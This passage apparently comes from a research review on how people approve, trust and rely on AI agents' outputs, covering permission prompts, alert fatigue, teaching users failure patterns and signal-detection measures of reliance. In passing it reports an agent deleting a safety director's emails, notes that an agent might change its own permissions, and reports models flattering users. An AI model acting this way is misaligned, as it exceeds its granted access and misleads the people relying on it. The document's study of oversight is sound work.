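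Commercial agents differ in how much of this control they offer. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five of them in May and June of that year. The Claude chatbot let users set each permission to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". ChatGPT's agent mode had no such settings for its remote browser, so users could not approve or deny what it did there. In Claude Cowork, users could not withdraw access to a folder once they had granted it, so someone who clicked "allow" to get through a single task may have been granting lasting access.

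### Why approvals become routine

If 99 of an agent's 100 requests are harmless, a doctor who approves them all without reading is right 99 times and saves time on each. The doctor may not learn about the harmful one until much later, if ever. Every uneventful approval makes the next request look less worth reading, so even a careful doctor can get into the habit of approving without reading.

Research on computer security warnings, which Poonsiriwong and colleagues review, supports this. People respond less to a warning the more often they see it, although changing its appearance slows the decline. They also ignore warnings more often when the warnings interrupt another task. Step-by-step approvals have both problems, because they look alike and interrupt the work. *Who Does What?* cites research in which forcing functions made automation bias worse, including through "alert fatigue" among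 physicians.

Suppose the clinic's agent takes 200 steps a day. In 180 of them it opens a record or edits an unsent draft, and in the other 20 it sends a message, books a test or changes a prescription. If the doctor has 20 minutes a day for approvals and the agent asks about every step, she has six seconds for each. If it asks only about the 20 consequential steps, she has a minute for each, which is enough to open the medication list before the ibuprofen advice goes out.

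In the earlier test for whether a check is worthwhile (*pqL* greater than *c*), an unnecessary request therefore adds its own cost *c*, including the seconds it takes to answer, and lowers *q*, the chance of catching an error, for all the other requests. Asking more often can then result in fewer caught errors.

### Asking only before costly or irreversible steps

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for scientific computing whose agents need the user's approval only for some actions. They can edit files in the user's project folders without asking, but must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory or submitting any job to run. Without the rule about other folders, an agent could freely edit its own settings and might change its own permissions. The developers call this level "approve". At the level below, "assist", the agent only proposes changes, and at the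 level above, "autopilot", it acts without confirmation. The developers have not moved any type of action to autopilot.

The clinic's equivalent would let the agent draft freely but make it stop before anything reaches a patient, a pharmacy or the permanent record. Some of Wheeler and colleagues' respondents wanted something close to this when they asked to keep the final say. The agent should also stop before deleting anything. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a news report about an agent that deleted the emails of Meta's AI safety director.

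Selective asking also has a weakness, because a reversible step can lead to an irreversible one. If the agent misreads a record while drafting a reply, the doctor first sees the consequence in a finished message that looks ready to send. The final request should therefore show what the message depends on. "Send reply to patient?" is easy to approve without thinking, so the request could instead read "This advises ibuprofen. Medication list not checked. Send?", which gives the doctor a reason to stop.

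Some products reduce the number of approval requests by having another AI review the agent's actions. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, has this option, but *How Agents Ask for Permission* found that users could only turn it on or off for all tools in a session at once. An AI reviewer doesn't get tired, but it may miss the same problems the agent misses. Its approval also isn't a person's judgment, so it isn't enough if the clinic must have a doctor decide on a prescription.

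Other systems are designed to learn how often each user wants to be asked. *Hedwig* (2026) presents a programming agent that asks less often after a user has approved most of its earlier requests. In its test, a simulated user with a 95% approval rate no longer had to approve low-risk plans in advance, but still had to approve changes to security-sensitive files. That exception is essential because an approval rate doesn't show whether the person is exercising judgment, just as the loan officers' rate of following a credit score doesn't. The agent would also ask a doctor less often if the doctor approved its requests without reading them.

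## Teaching users where a system fails

A doctor can read every draft carefully and still miss the wrong ones. The screen may not show, for example, that the software tends to attribute symptoms to overuse whenever a patient mentions sport. Doctors can learn this by using the software and later finding out which drafts were wrong, or someone can teach them before they start.

### Learning from an adviser's record

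In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments on how people respond to an adviser's track record. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually a language model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer.

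In the first three experiments, the adviser was right on all, half or none of the first four questions. On the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others didn't.

| Fifth question | Adviser's record | Switched, with feedback | Switched, without feedback |
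|---|---|---|---|
| Participant unsure, adviser right about half the time (Experiments 1 and 2) | Always right | 95% | 90% |
| | Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| | Never right | 61% | 89% |
| Participant sure and right, adviser wrong (Experiment 3) | Always right | 67% | 38% |
| | Never right | 21% | 48% |

When people received feedback, they followed the adviser that had always been right more than the one that had always been wrong. Without it, the adviser's record made no significant difference.

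Feedback also did some harm. Everyone who switched in Experiment 3 gave up a correct answer they had been sure of. Among people whose adviser had been right four times, 67% switched if they had received feedback, compared with 38% if they hadn't. They had learned from the feedback that the adviser was usually right, but not how to notice when it was wrong. The radiologists described in *Augmentation or erosion?* likewise saw ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one. Four right answers are also weak evidence that an adviser is reliable, since one that is right 80% of the time will get four in a row right about 41% of the time.

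People sometimes noticed errors without becoming more cautious. In Experiment 3, when participants without feedback initially disagreed with the adviser on the first four questions, they accepted 81% of its true arguments but only 48% of its false ones. Yet on the fifth question, they were no less likely to follow an adviser that had made false arguments. In Experiment 1, participants who received feedback rated the adviser that was never right at 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but 61% of them still took its advice on the last question.

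The fourth experiment, in which everyone received feedback, compared a newer model, GPT-5, with human advisers. When participants disagreed with their adviser on the first question, 83% switched to the model's answer and 50% to the human's. By the last question, 90% followed a model that had always been right and 55% followed one that had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, not a significant difference. Trust in the model started high and fell when people saw it make mistakes, so new users mainly need to hear about its errors.

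Participants had no money at stake and held only five short conversations, so people may learn more over months of use, though they may also get much less feedback. Jones and colleagues point out that the results of financial or career advice arrive late and depend on many other things, while some questions about history or relationships never get a definite answer.

A doctor has the same problem with the elbow. Suppose two messages a day describe a new pain, the draft is wrong about the cause in one case in ten, and the doctor learns the true cause in one case in ten. The doctor will discover about one such error every 50 working days. Many pains also go away regardless of their cause, so a patient's recovery doesn't confirm the diagnosis. A clinic that wants its doctors to learn from experience would have to collect later test results and diagnoses and show them next to the original drafts.

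### How errors affect later use

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) measured how much people would pay to use an AI tool after seeing it fail. The 577 participants watched the tool attempt ten diagrams and make one, three or five errors. They then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, writing the instructions themselves. A successful diagram earned 50 cents. The computer drew a random price, and participants who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what the chance is worth to them.

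| Errors seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Value of a chance at that success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

The last column shows the 50-cent reward multiplied by the success rate people had seen. The bids fell by 6 cents while this value fell by 20 cents, so people reacted to errors in the right direction but only weakly. Some may have bid low because they doubted their own instructions or didn't want to write them.

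Anthis and colleagues expected errors on simple diagrams to put people off more than errors on complicated ones, because a tool that fails at easy tasks seems unpredictable. But the average bids for the tool, 23 and 25 cents, did not differ significantly. The researchers suggest that people may accept an odd pattern of strengths if it is clear, as with a calculator that is excellent at arithmetic and can do nothing else. However, the average bid measures how much people wanted the tool overall, not whether they wanted it for the diagrams it could draw.

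Doctors also use one system for several tasks, and their experience with one task affects what they expect from the system on the next. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people checked grammar, planned trips and answered questions about pictures with a simulated AI. It was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on trips and 90% on pictures. Participants did ten rounds of each task in random order, saw the right answer after every round and repeatedly estimated the AI's accuracy.

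Someone who finished a task with an estimate 10 points higher started the next with one 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat this as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict, since a person who knows nothing about an AI's travel planning can reasonably take its grammar as a weak clue. But the clue was useless in this experiment, and correct drafts about appointments may be a similarly poor guide to the software's diagnoses.

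Participants also changed their estimates only about half as much as Bayes' rule requires. Suppose a doctor thinks the drafts are 70% accurate, and holds that belief as firmly as if she had seen seven right drafts and three wrong ones. One more wrong draft should lower her estimate to 7/11, or about 64%. If she adjusts half as much, she will put it at about 67%. These participants saw the right answer every time, so missing feedback can't be the only cause of slow learning.

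### Teaching failure patterns before use

Teaching can save users from having to discover each weakness through their own mistakes. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, developed a largely automated way to do this. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, divide the approach into four stages:

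1. **Sort the cases.** Researchers run the model on cases with known answers and separate its successes from its failures.
2. **Describe the patterns.** Software looks for groups of similar cases in which the model often fails, and a language model describes each group in words.
3. **Teach the patterns.** Users learn when to ignore the model and practise on examples.
4. **Test the users.** Researchers check whether the lessons helped.

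Mozannar and colleagues added data about people to the first stage. They recorded how well people did alone and when they chose to use the AI, then looked for groups of cases where people chose wrongly. The resulting lesson could therefore also be to use the AI more.

A language model described a group by comparing examples from inside and outside it. One group contained pictures of empty highways at night. The first description left out that the roads were empty, so it also matched busy city streets. The software found such mismatches and had the model rewrite the description until it mentioned a "clear and uncongested highway".

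Before the lessons, users saw a card listing the AI's average accuracy and how it varied. In the main experiment, people looked for traffic lights in blurred pictures taken from cars. The card showed that the AI was right on 90% of pictures with more than five traffic lights but 62% of those with one to four. In each lesson, users judged a picture, could use the AI's answer, and found out whether they and the AI were right. They then read a description of the group the picture belonged to and looked at more examples. At the end, they repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

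People who used the AI after taking the lessons judged 82.6% of new pictures correctly, compared with 77.2% for people who used it without the lessons (*p* = 0.042 after correction for multiple comparisons). The AI alone got 79.0% right and people alone 78.5%. The lessons may therefore have produced complementarity, although Mozannar and colleagues did not test the trained group against the AI alone.

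It is less clear that the written descriptions were responsible. Another group practised on examples chosen by an older method and received feedback but no descriptions. It got 80.4% right, which was not significantly better than no lessons, but the gap of about two points between this group and the one given descriptions could also be chance. People who had the lessons and also saw the advice on the screen got 79.9% right, so adding the advice did not help.

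### Which patterns are worth teaching

Users can remember only a few warnings, so a teacher has to choose. Stringham and colleagues propose two measures. Let *W* be all the cases the model gets wrong, *C* all those it gets right, and *G* the group of cases that fit a pattern. Then

coverage = (number of cases in both *G* and *W*) / (number of cases in *W*)

error ratio = (number of cases in both *G* and *W*) / (number of cases in both *G* and *C*).

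Coverage is the share of the model's errors that fall within the pattern. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers per right answer within the pattern, so a ratio of 0.5 means one answer in three is wrong.

Suppose the clinic's software gets 100 of 1,000 drafts wrong, and the clinic considers three warnings.

| Pattern | Wrong drafts | Right drafts | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
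| The draft names the cause of a new pain | 32 | 48 | 32% | 0.67 |
| The draft involves any medical judgment | 90 | 410 | 90% | 0.22 |
| The draft recommends a painkiller to a patient on a blood thinner | 5 | 1 | 5% | 5 |

The warning about medical judgment covers nearly every error, but it would also make the doctor suspicious of 410 correct drafts. The warning about new pain is more useful, even though it covers only a third of the errors, because 40% of the drafts it flags are wrong.

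Neither measure accounts for how well the doctor would do without the draft. If the doctor alone would be right in 80% of cases, ignoring the 80 drafts about new pain would raise the number of right answers in those cases from 48 to 64. Ignoring all 500 drafts that involve medical judgment would lower the number of right answers across those 500 cases from 410 to 400. The measures also leave out how much harm an error does. The painkiller warning covers only 5% of the errors, but the clinic should teach it first because those errors could cause serious bleeding.

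### Why the lessons did not help with a language model

Mozannar and colleagues also tried their method with GPT-3.5-turbo, a language model that is now long out of date. People answered multiple-choice exam questions on subjects from MMLU, a widely used test, and could see the model's answer and a one-sentence explanation. They got 75.0% right without the lessons and 74.4% with them.

Mozannar and colleagues offer two reasons. The model was much more accurate than the participants, who got only 52.8% right on their own, and its explanations sometimes included a statement that it couldn't answer, which already showed people when to be careful. Everyone had also seen the card listing the AI's strengths and weaknesses, so the comparison measured only what the lessons added.

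Stringham and colleagues looked for faults in the method itself, first checking whether the model's errors formed patterns. They grouped the questions by subject and set a minimum error ratio of 0.5. All of the mathematics subjects met this threshold, as did two health subjects that together covered 36.7% of the errors in health. The problem was therefore not a lack of teachable patterns.

The descriptions were a more likely cause. Stringham and colleagues tested whether several methods could rediscover the subjects they had identified, and scored each match from 1 (none) to 5 (perfect). The method of Mozannar and colleagues scored 2.4 on mathematics and 2.7 on health, and descriptions that score at this level often leave out something essential. Giving a language model all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common scored 4.5 and 3.5. These scores are indirect evidence about the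 original lessons, because Stringham and colleagues had adapted Mozannar's method to look only for the model's errors instead of comparing the model with people.

The test may also have been unable to detect what people had learned. Suppose the lessons singled out a third of the questions, and the model was right on half of those. People who ignored the model on these questions and got 52.8% right would gain about 3 points on them, or 1 point overall. The gain would be small because knowing that the model is likely to be wrong doesn't help much when people don't know the answer either. The standard error of each group's average was 1.7 points, so the experiment would probably have missed a gain of this size.

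Stringham and colleagues therefore tested whether people could predict the model's errors. Twenty participants read exam questions and said whether they would use the AI for each one, without having to answer the question. They then studied the descriptions from the original experiment and judged the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 improved, and the average gain was large (Cohen's *d* = 0.88, *p* = 0.0009).

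This is weaker evidence than it seems, because no group judged the questions twice without the lessons, so some of the gain may have come from thinking about the same questions again. In addition, the participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, recruited after many people in an online pilot misunderstood the task.

The results by topic show how a vague warning can backfire. People's accuracy at predicting errors rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios. Stringham and colleagues found that people had applied descriptions to questions that didn't clearly match them. Similarly, a doctor warned about "sports injuries" might distrust a correct draft about a tennis player's blood pressure.

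Predicting errors is still useful to someone who has another way to get the answer. The exam participants could only guess, but a doctor who expects the draft to be wrong about the elbow can phone the patient.

### When the model changes

A list of failures applies to one version of a system. Stringham and colleagues compared models on 4,900 school mathematics problems, grouped by required skill. GPT-3.5-turbo had five skills with an error ratio of at least 0.5, which together covered 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o had one, which covered 11.2%. Most warnings about the older model's five weaknesses would have been outdated for GPT-4o users, and a new lesson on the remaining one would have missed most of its errors. Teaching users where better models fail may therefore be harder, because the remaining errors are more scattered, although grouping the problems differently might reveal other patterns.

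An outdated warning can lead users to make more mistakes. Suppose an update cuts the number of wrong drafts about new pain from 32 to 8 out of 80. The software now gets 72 right, while a doctor who still ignores the drafts gets 64. Following the old warning used to add 16 right answers, but now it loses eight. The update may also introduce new errors that no one has warned the doctor about.

Users may not choose when a model is replaced. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 before Jones and colleagues finished their experiments, so they used GPT-5 for the last one. On comparable questions, GPT-4.5 abandoned a false position in 4.6% of conversations, but GPT-5 never did. GPT-5 also flattered participants in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5. Users who had learned to spot a false answer by watching the model back down would have lost that weak signal.

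A clinic could keep a few hundred old messages with known outcomes, run each new version on them, and recalculate the coverage and error ratio of every warning. Doctors would then need to hear only what had changed. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that public education could include reports on how models are expected to behave, because a score of 85% on MMLU means little to most users. Each report would need a date and the name of the model version it describes.

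Some warnings will last longer than others. A better model may fix mistakes about elbows that come from bad reasoning. But if the software makes those mistakes because patients don't mention a fever, a better model will still lack that information unless it asks. It is therefore more worthwhile to teach users what information the software lacks than what it currently gets wrong.

### Teaching people to check

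Teachers can also train habits that don't depend on a particular model. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which 77 people solved quizzes, summarised articles and planned trips with a chatbot into which the researchers had inserted plausible false information. People who overrelied less took care to understand the task first and looked through the material in detail. Those who overrelied more didn't take the time to understand the task, copied whole paragraphs and sometimes accepted false information despite hesitating over it. The first group's habits are sensible to teach, but the study doesn't show that teaching them would reduce overreliance.

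*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026), a school experiment, came closer to testing this. 76 French pupils aged about 13 to 15 attended a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail, and practised improving questions and judging answers. Two days later, they and 40 pupils who had not attended solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested question for the chatbot, and half of these left out important information.

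| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted an incomplete question | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a complete question | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up after using an incomplete question | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average final score, out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The workshop clearly changed pupils' behavior, but its effect on their judgment is less certain. Pupils who attended were better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct. They were not significantly better at telling complete questions from incomplete ones (*p* = 0.15), so part of the change may have been a general reluctance to accept suggestions. Asking the same chatbot a follow-up question doesn't verify its answer, and Clerc and colleagues did not measure whether pupils checked facts elsewhere.

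The groups may also have differed from the start. The researchers assigned whole classes according to the timetable and had no measure of the pupils' earlier ability in science. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test.

Other results suggest that short courses have limited effects. Clerc and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Puppart and Aru in which a brief AI literacy lesson did not reduce overreliance on ChatGPT's wrong recommendations. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026), 60 people ranked options in survival scenarios, first alone and then with an AI. They did this before and after training in how to write prompts, some of which focused on sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with its user. After training, the AI repeated people's mistaken rankings less often, but their errors still affected its advice.

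*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites work suggesting that language models help doctors more when the doctors also receive AI literacy training. But such training may help doctors use good advice without teaching them to resist bad advice. The Pakistani physicians who saw altered recommendations did worse despite a 20-hour course.

Self-rating questionnaires can't settle whether such training works. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tests a course where people play the part of a model in training, and has them rate statements such as "I can prevent AI from influencing me in my everyday decisions". People can sincerely agree and be wrong. In the French school, pupils' ratings of their own knowledge and habits did not reliably predict how they used the chatbot. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people who rated their AI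 literacy higher started out more optimistic about the AI's accuracy, including on the grammar task, where it was usually wrong.

A habit of checking stays useful longer than a list of known failures, but it takes time on every draft and doesn't show the doctor which sentence to doubt. A list does, but it soon goes out of date. A clinic could teach both by having doctors practise on old messages with known outcomes. For each draft, they would say whether they would send it, name the fact that would change their mind, and then learn what was actually wrong with the patient. They would get feedback in an afternoon that might otherwise take months. The set should include plenty of correct drafts, because if every draft contained an error, doctors could get a perfect score by rejecting them all.

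## Measuring whether people accept the right outputs

A clinic that has its doctors practise on old messages gets a record of which drafts they accepted and which drafts were right. Some ways of summarising that record would make useless training look successful.

### What acceptance, accuracy and trust leave out

The acceptance rate is the share of AI outputs a person accepts, whether those outputs are right or wrong. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) imagine an AI that answers 10 yes-or-no questions and gets seven right. Someone who accepts the seven right answers and rejects the other three gets all 10 questions right. Someone who accepts the three wrong answers and four of the right ones has the same acceptance rate but gets only four questions right.

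Final accuracy can hide just as much. Schoeffer and colleagues also imagine two interface changes that each raise accuracy from 50% to 60%. The table shows what people do on 100 yes-or-no questions, 70 of which the AI gets right.

| | Right answers accepted (of 70) | Wrong answers accepted (of 30) | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original interface | 35 | 15 | 50% |
| Change A | 30 | 0 | 60% |
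| Change B | 60 | 30 | 60% |

With change A, people catch every error but also reject 40 right answers. With change B, they catch no errors, and accuracy rises only because they accept more answers from an AI that is usually right.

People can gain accuracy by accepting more of an AI's answers, even if they can't tell right answers from wrong ones. If an AI's yes-or-no answers are right a share *a* of the time and someone accepts a share *A* of them at random, that person's expected accuracy is *aA* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *A*). With an AI that is right 70% of the time, accepting 90% of its answers instead of 50% raises expected accuracy from 50% to 66%.

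Something similar seems to have happened in the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026). Explanations raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. People overruled wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, which was not a significant difference. There was also no detectable difference between how explanations affected acceptance of right advice and how they affected acceptance of wrong advice, so the higher score is not evidence that explanations helped people tell the two apart.

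Random acceptance is also a useful comparison for older results. In a 2021 experiment by Han Liu and colleagues that Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed, people followed an AI's advice 85.9% of the time and made the right decision 61.5% of the time. The AI was right about 67.4% of the time, so accepting the same share of its advice at random would have led to the right decision about 62.5% of the time.

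A small test can also make people look better than the AI by luck. Someone who randomly accepts seven of 10 answers from an AI that gets seven right has an 18.3% chance of beating it.

The acceptance rate is still worth recording because it limits how accurate people can be. If an AI gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, anyone who accepts fewer than 80 of its answers must reject more than 10 correct ones and will do worse than the AI alone.

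Asking people how much they trust a system is a poor substitute for observing what they do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who said they relied more on the AI did follow its advice more often, but their ratings explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it (*r* = 0.425). People who used the underlying evidence in their decisions tended to give lower ratings. A clinic that judged its software by such ratings might prefer an interface that discourages people from checking the evidence.

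### Asking for an answer before and after the advice

When a doctor and a draft both give overuse as the cause, the doctor may have relied on the draft or reached the same conclusion alone. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, deal with this by using a design from research on human advisers. People answer a question, see the AI's answer and then answer again. The researchers set aside the cases in which the person's first answer matches the AI's, and calculate two rates from the rest:

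relative AI reliance = (wrong first answers changed to the AI's right answer) / (wrong first answers for which the AI was right)

relative self-reliance = (right first answers kept against the AI's wrong answer) / (right first answers for which the AI was wrong).

Underreliance lowers relative AI reliance, and overreliance lowers relative self-reliance. Someone who always sided with whichever party was right would score 100% on both.

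Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They chose the 16 reviews so that the AI was wrong about half of them. One group saw only the AI's verdict, while the other also saw the words that influenced that verdict highlighted. The last column of the table is 100% minus relative self-reliance.

| | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Wrong advice followed |
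|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 29.6% | 71.9% | 28.1% |
| Verdict and highlighted words | 38.9% | 69.5% | 30.6% |

Schemmer and colleagues interpret the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but someone who rarely changes their answers will also have high relative self-reliance, without recognising anything. The participants mostly kept their first answers, and they followed right advice only 29.6% of the time, barely more often than wrong advice. Liu's dermatology participants likewise kept most of their first answers, right or wrong.

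The highlighting seems to have helped people tell right advice from wrong. Because the AI was right exactly half the time, people could not have become more accurate just by following it more often. Yet after seeing the advice, the group with highlighting improved by 2.45 percentage points, while the other group got worse by 1.56 (*p* = 0.02 for the difference). A trust questionnaire alone would not have shown this, since the two groups' average ratings were 4.40 and 4.45 out of 7.

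The two rates can also show a general shift towards acceptance. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples produced higher relative AI reliance than explanations that only pointed out features, and lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. If people simply accepted more advice, relative AI reliance would be expected to rise and relative self-reliance to fall.

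Answering first is itself a forcing function, so this design can change the behaviour it measures. Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Tejeda and colleagues in which people followed the AI less, and were less accurate, when they had to answer before seeing its advice. Doctors tested this way may therefore behave differently when the draft is already on the screen.

### Separating discrimination from readiness to accept

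Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people distinguish signals from noise, measures discrimination and readiness to accept as two separate numbers. In this model, each output seems more or less sound to a doctor. Right outputs seem sounder on average, but some wrong ones seem sounder than some right ones, so the two groups form overlapping bell curves. The doctor accepts every output that seems sounder than some threshold.

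Discrimination, written *d*′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The bias, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. If *H* is the share of right outputs the doctor accepts and *F* the share of wrong ones, then

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

The function *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. A doctor who can't tell right outputs from wrong ones has a *d*′ of 0. A doctor with a negative *c* tends to accept outputs, and one with a positive *c* tends to reject them.

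Suppose a doctor accepts 95% of right drafts and 90% of wrong ones. The clinic separately tries training and a delay before each draft appears. The last two columns assume 1,000 drafts, 900 of them right.

| | Accepts right drafts | Accepts wrong drafts | *d*′ | *c* | Right drafts rejected | Wrong drafts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original screen | 95% | 90% | 0.36 | −1.46 | 45 | 90 |
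| With the delay | 75% | 62% | 0.37 | −0.49 | 225 | 62 |
| After training | 90% | 40% | 1.53 | −0.51 | 90 | 40 |

The delay cut overreliance from 90% to 62% but left discrimination almost unchanged. The doctor became more reluctant to accept any draft, and rejected 28 more wrong drafts but also 180 more right ones. With training, the doctor rejected 50 more wrong drafts and only 45 more right ones.

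The delay didn't raise *d*′, even though the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong drafts grew from 5 percentage points to 13. Rates have little room to differ when both are close to 100%, so a wider gap at lower rates doesn't necessarily mean that people are better at telling right drafts from wrong ones. This conclusion assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide. Researchers can test this by asking people how sure they are, which shows what they would accept at several thresholds.

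On the logic questions in Bo and colleagues' experiment, highlighting uncertain words had an effect a little like the delay's. People followed much less of the wrong advice, but *d*′ rose only from about 0.26 to 0.36.

Where the threshold should be depends on how common errors are and how much harm they do. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies signal detection to people checking AI-assisted work, gives a formula for the best threshold. In simplified form, it is

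β* = (share right / share wrong) × (cost of rejecting a right statement / cost of accepting a wrong one).

The doctor should reject a statement if its warning signs are more than β* times as likely in a wrong statement as in a right one. If nine statements in ten are right and accepting a wrong one is nine times as bad as rejecting a right one, β* is 1. A mistake in advice about ibuprofen could do far more harm, so β* might be 0.1, and the doctor should reject a statement on weaker warning signs, even if it is probably right. A low acceptance rate can therefore be sensible for medication but wasteful for appointments.

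The calculation is unreliable when there are few wrong outputs. If someone accepts none of the wrong outputs or all of the right ones, *d*′ becomes infinite, so researchers commonly add 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of outputs. In the simulation by Biro and colleagues, each doctor saw 14 right drafts and four wrong ones. With this correction, a doctor who judged every draft correctly would have a *d*′ of 3.1, and one who missed a single error would have 2.4. Four errors are too few to rank individual doctors, but pooling many doctors' results can still show whether a new screen helps.

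People can also get a high *d*′ without using the AI's advice. Someone who ignores the AI and gets 80% of yes-or-no questions right will agree with about 80% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones, which gives a *d*′ of 1.68. To study how people respond to the advice, researchers have to look at cases where it contradicts the person's first answer.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 10 datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. When the AI disagreed with people, they took its advice 34% of the time if it was right and rejected it 80% of the time if it was wrong. These averages imply that people were poor at telling right advice from wrong (*d*′ of about 0.43) and reluctant to change their minds (*c* of about 0.63). Explanations did not consistently help them tell the two apart.

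Berger and colleagues propose having a person and the AI answer independently, so that no one has to judge the AI's advice. If the two answers differ, a second person who hasn't seen either one breaks the tie. In simulations based on the datasets, this was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people advice, but it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

The gain came mostly from siding with the AI more often. On average, there were about 34 disagreements in every 100 cases, and the AI was right in about 21 of them and wrong in about 13. People given advice would have settled about 18 of the 34 correctly, and the second person about 21. Always siding with the AI would also have settled about 21 correctly, without the second person. For the extra work, the clinic would get a person who independently agrees with every final decision.

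### How much performance people lose, and why

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues against judging reliance one output at a time. When people using an AI do worse than the AI alone, they would have done better by following its advice more often. Yet researchers who count mistakes in the same experiment may find that most came from accepting wrong advice, and conclude that people should follow the AI less.

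Guo and colleagues instead define reliance as the probability that someone follows the AI when the two disagree. They compare people with an ideal decision-maker who knows how likely the person and the AI each are to be right, given everything visible about the case, and picks the better answer. They define overreliance as following the AI more often than this ideal decision-maker would, rather than as accepting a wrong output.

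Suppose a doctor and the clinic's software disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions. Sixty concern patients the doctor has recently examined, and the doctor is right on 80% of these. The software is right on 90% of the other 40. The doctor follows the software 50 times, on 30 of the 40 questions where it is usually right and 20 of the 60 where it usually isn't.

| | Times the software is followed | Right answers |
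|---|---|---|
| Always following the doctor, the better of the two overall | 0 | 52 |
| What the doctor actually does | 50 | 64 |
| Best possible result when following the software 50 times | 50 | 78 |
| Best possible result | 40 | 84 |

The doctor ends up 20 right answers short of the best possible result. The doctor loses six of them by following the software too often, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss, and the other 14 by following it on the wrong questions, which they call discrimination loss. To compare experiments, they divide each loss by the most the pair could gain over the better of the two alone, which here is 84 − 52 = 32. The reliance loss is then 19% and the discrimination loss 44%.

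Guo and colleagues applied this method to a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues on law school admissions questions, where people and the AI were about equally accurate. People using the AI had done better than either alone, but adding explanations had not helped significantly. Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the lost performance was discrimination loss. Making people warier of the AI in general would therefore have helped little, and a better explanation would have been one that helped them see which answers to doubt.

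Guo and colleagues' main estimates probably exaggerate the discrimination loss, because they treat the ideal decision-maker as knowing how each case in the data turned out. Some errors may have left no clue anyone could have noticed. Guo and colleagues report reaching the same conclusions with a more cautious calculation that groups similar cases together.

They also reanalysed a 2021 experiment by Fogliato and colleagues on predicting whether defendants would be rearrested. When people answered before seeing the AI's prediction, their reliance loss was lower but their discrimination loss was slightly higher. Like the delay in the clinic example, answering first changed how much people relied on the AI but did not help them judge when to rely on it.

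A third reanalysis looked at Lai and Tan's 2019 experiment on fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even the ideal decision-maker would barely have beaten it, so no interface could have shown much complementarity. A clinic should estimate the largest possible gain before it tests a new screen, or it may wrongly attribute a small gain to the screen's design.

### What studies measure now

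*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, the review from April 2026, examined 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance through people's behaviour. Accuracy was the most common measure, used in 16 of them. Thirteen measured overreliance, eight underreliance, 10 relative AI reliance and nine relative self-reliance. The review's list of measures does not include *d*′.

The studies are more consistent in method, and 20 of them had people answer both before and after the advice. But 20 also relied on novices, and seven used a simulated AI. Most measured a single session, so they can't show how reliance changes over weeks.

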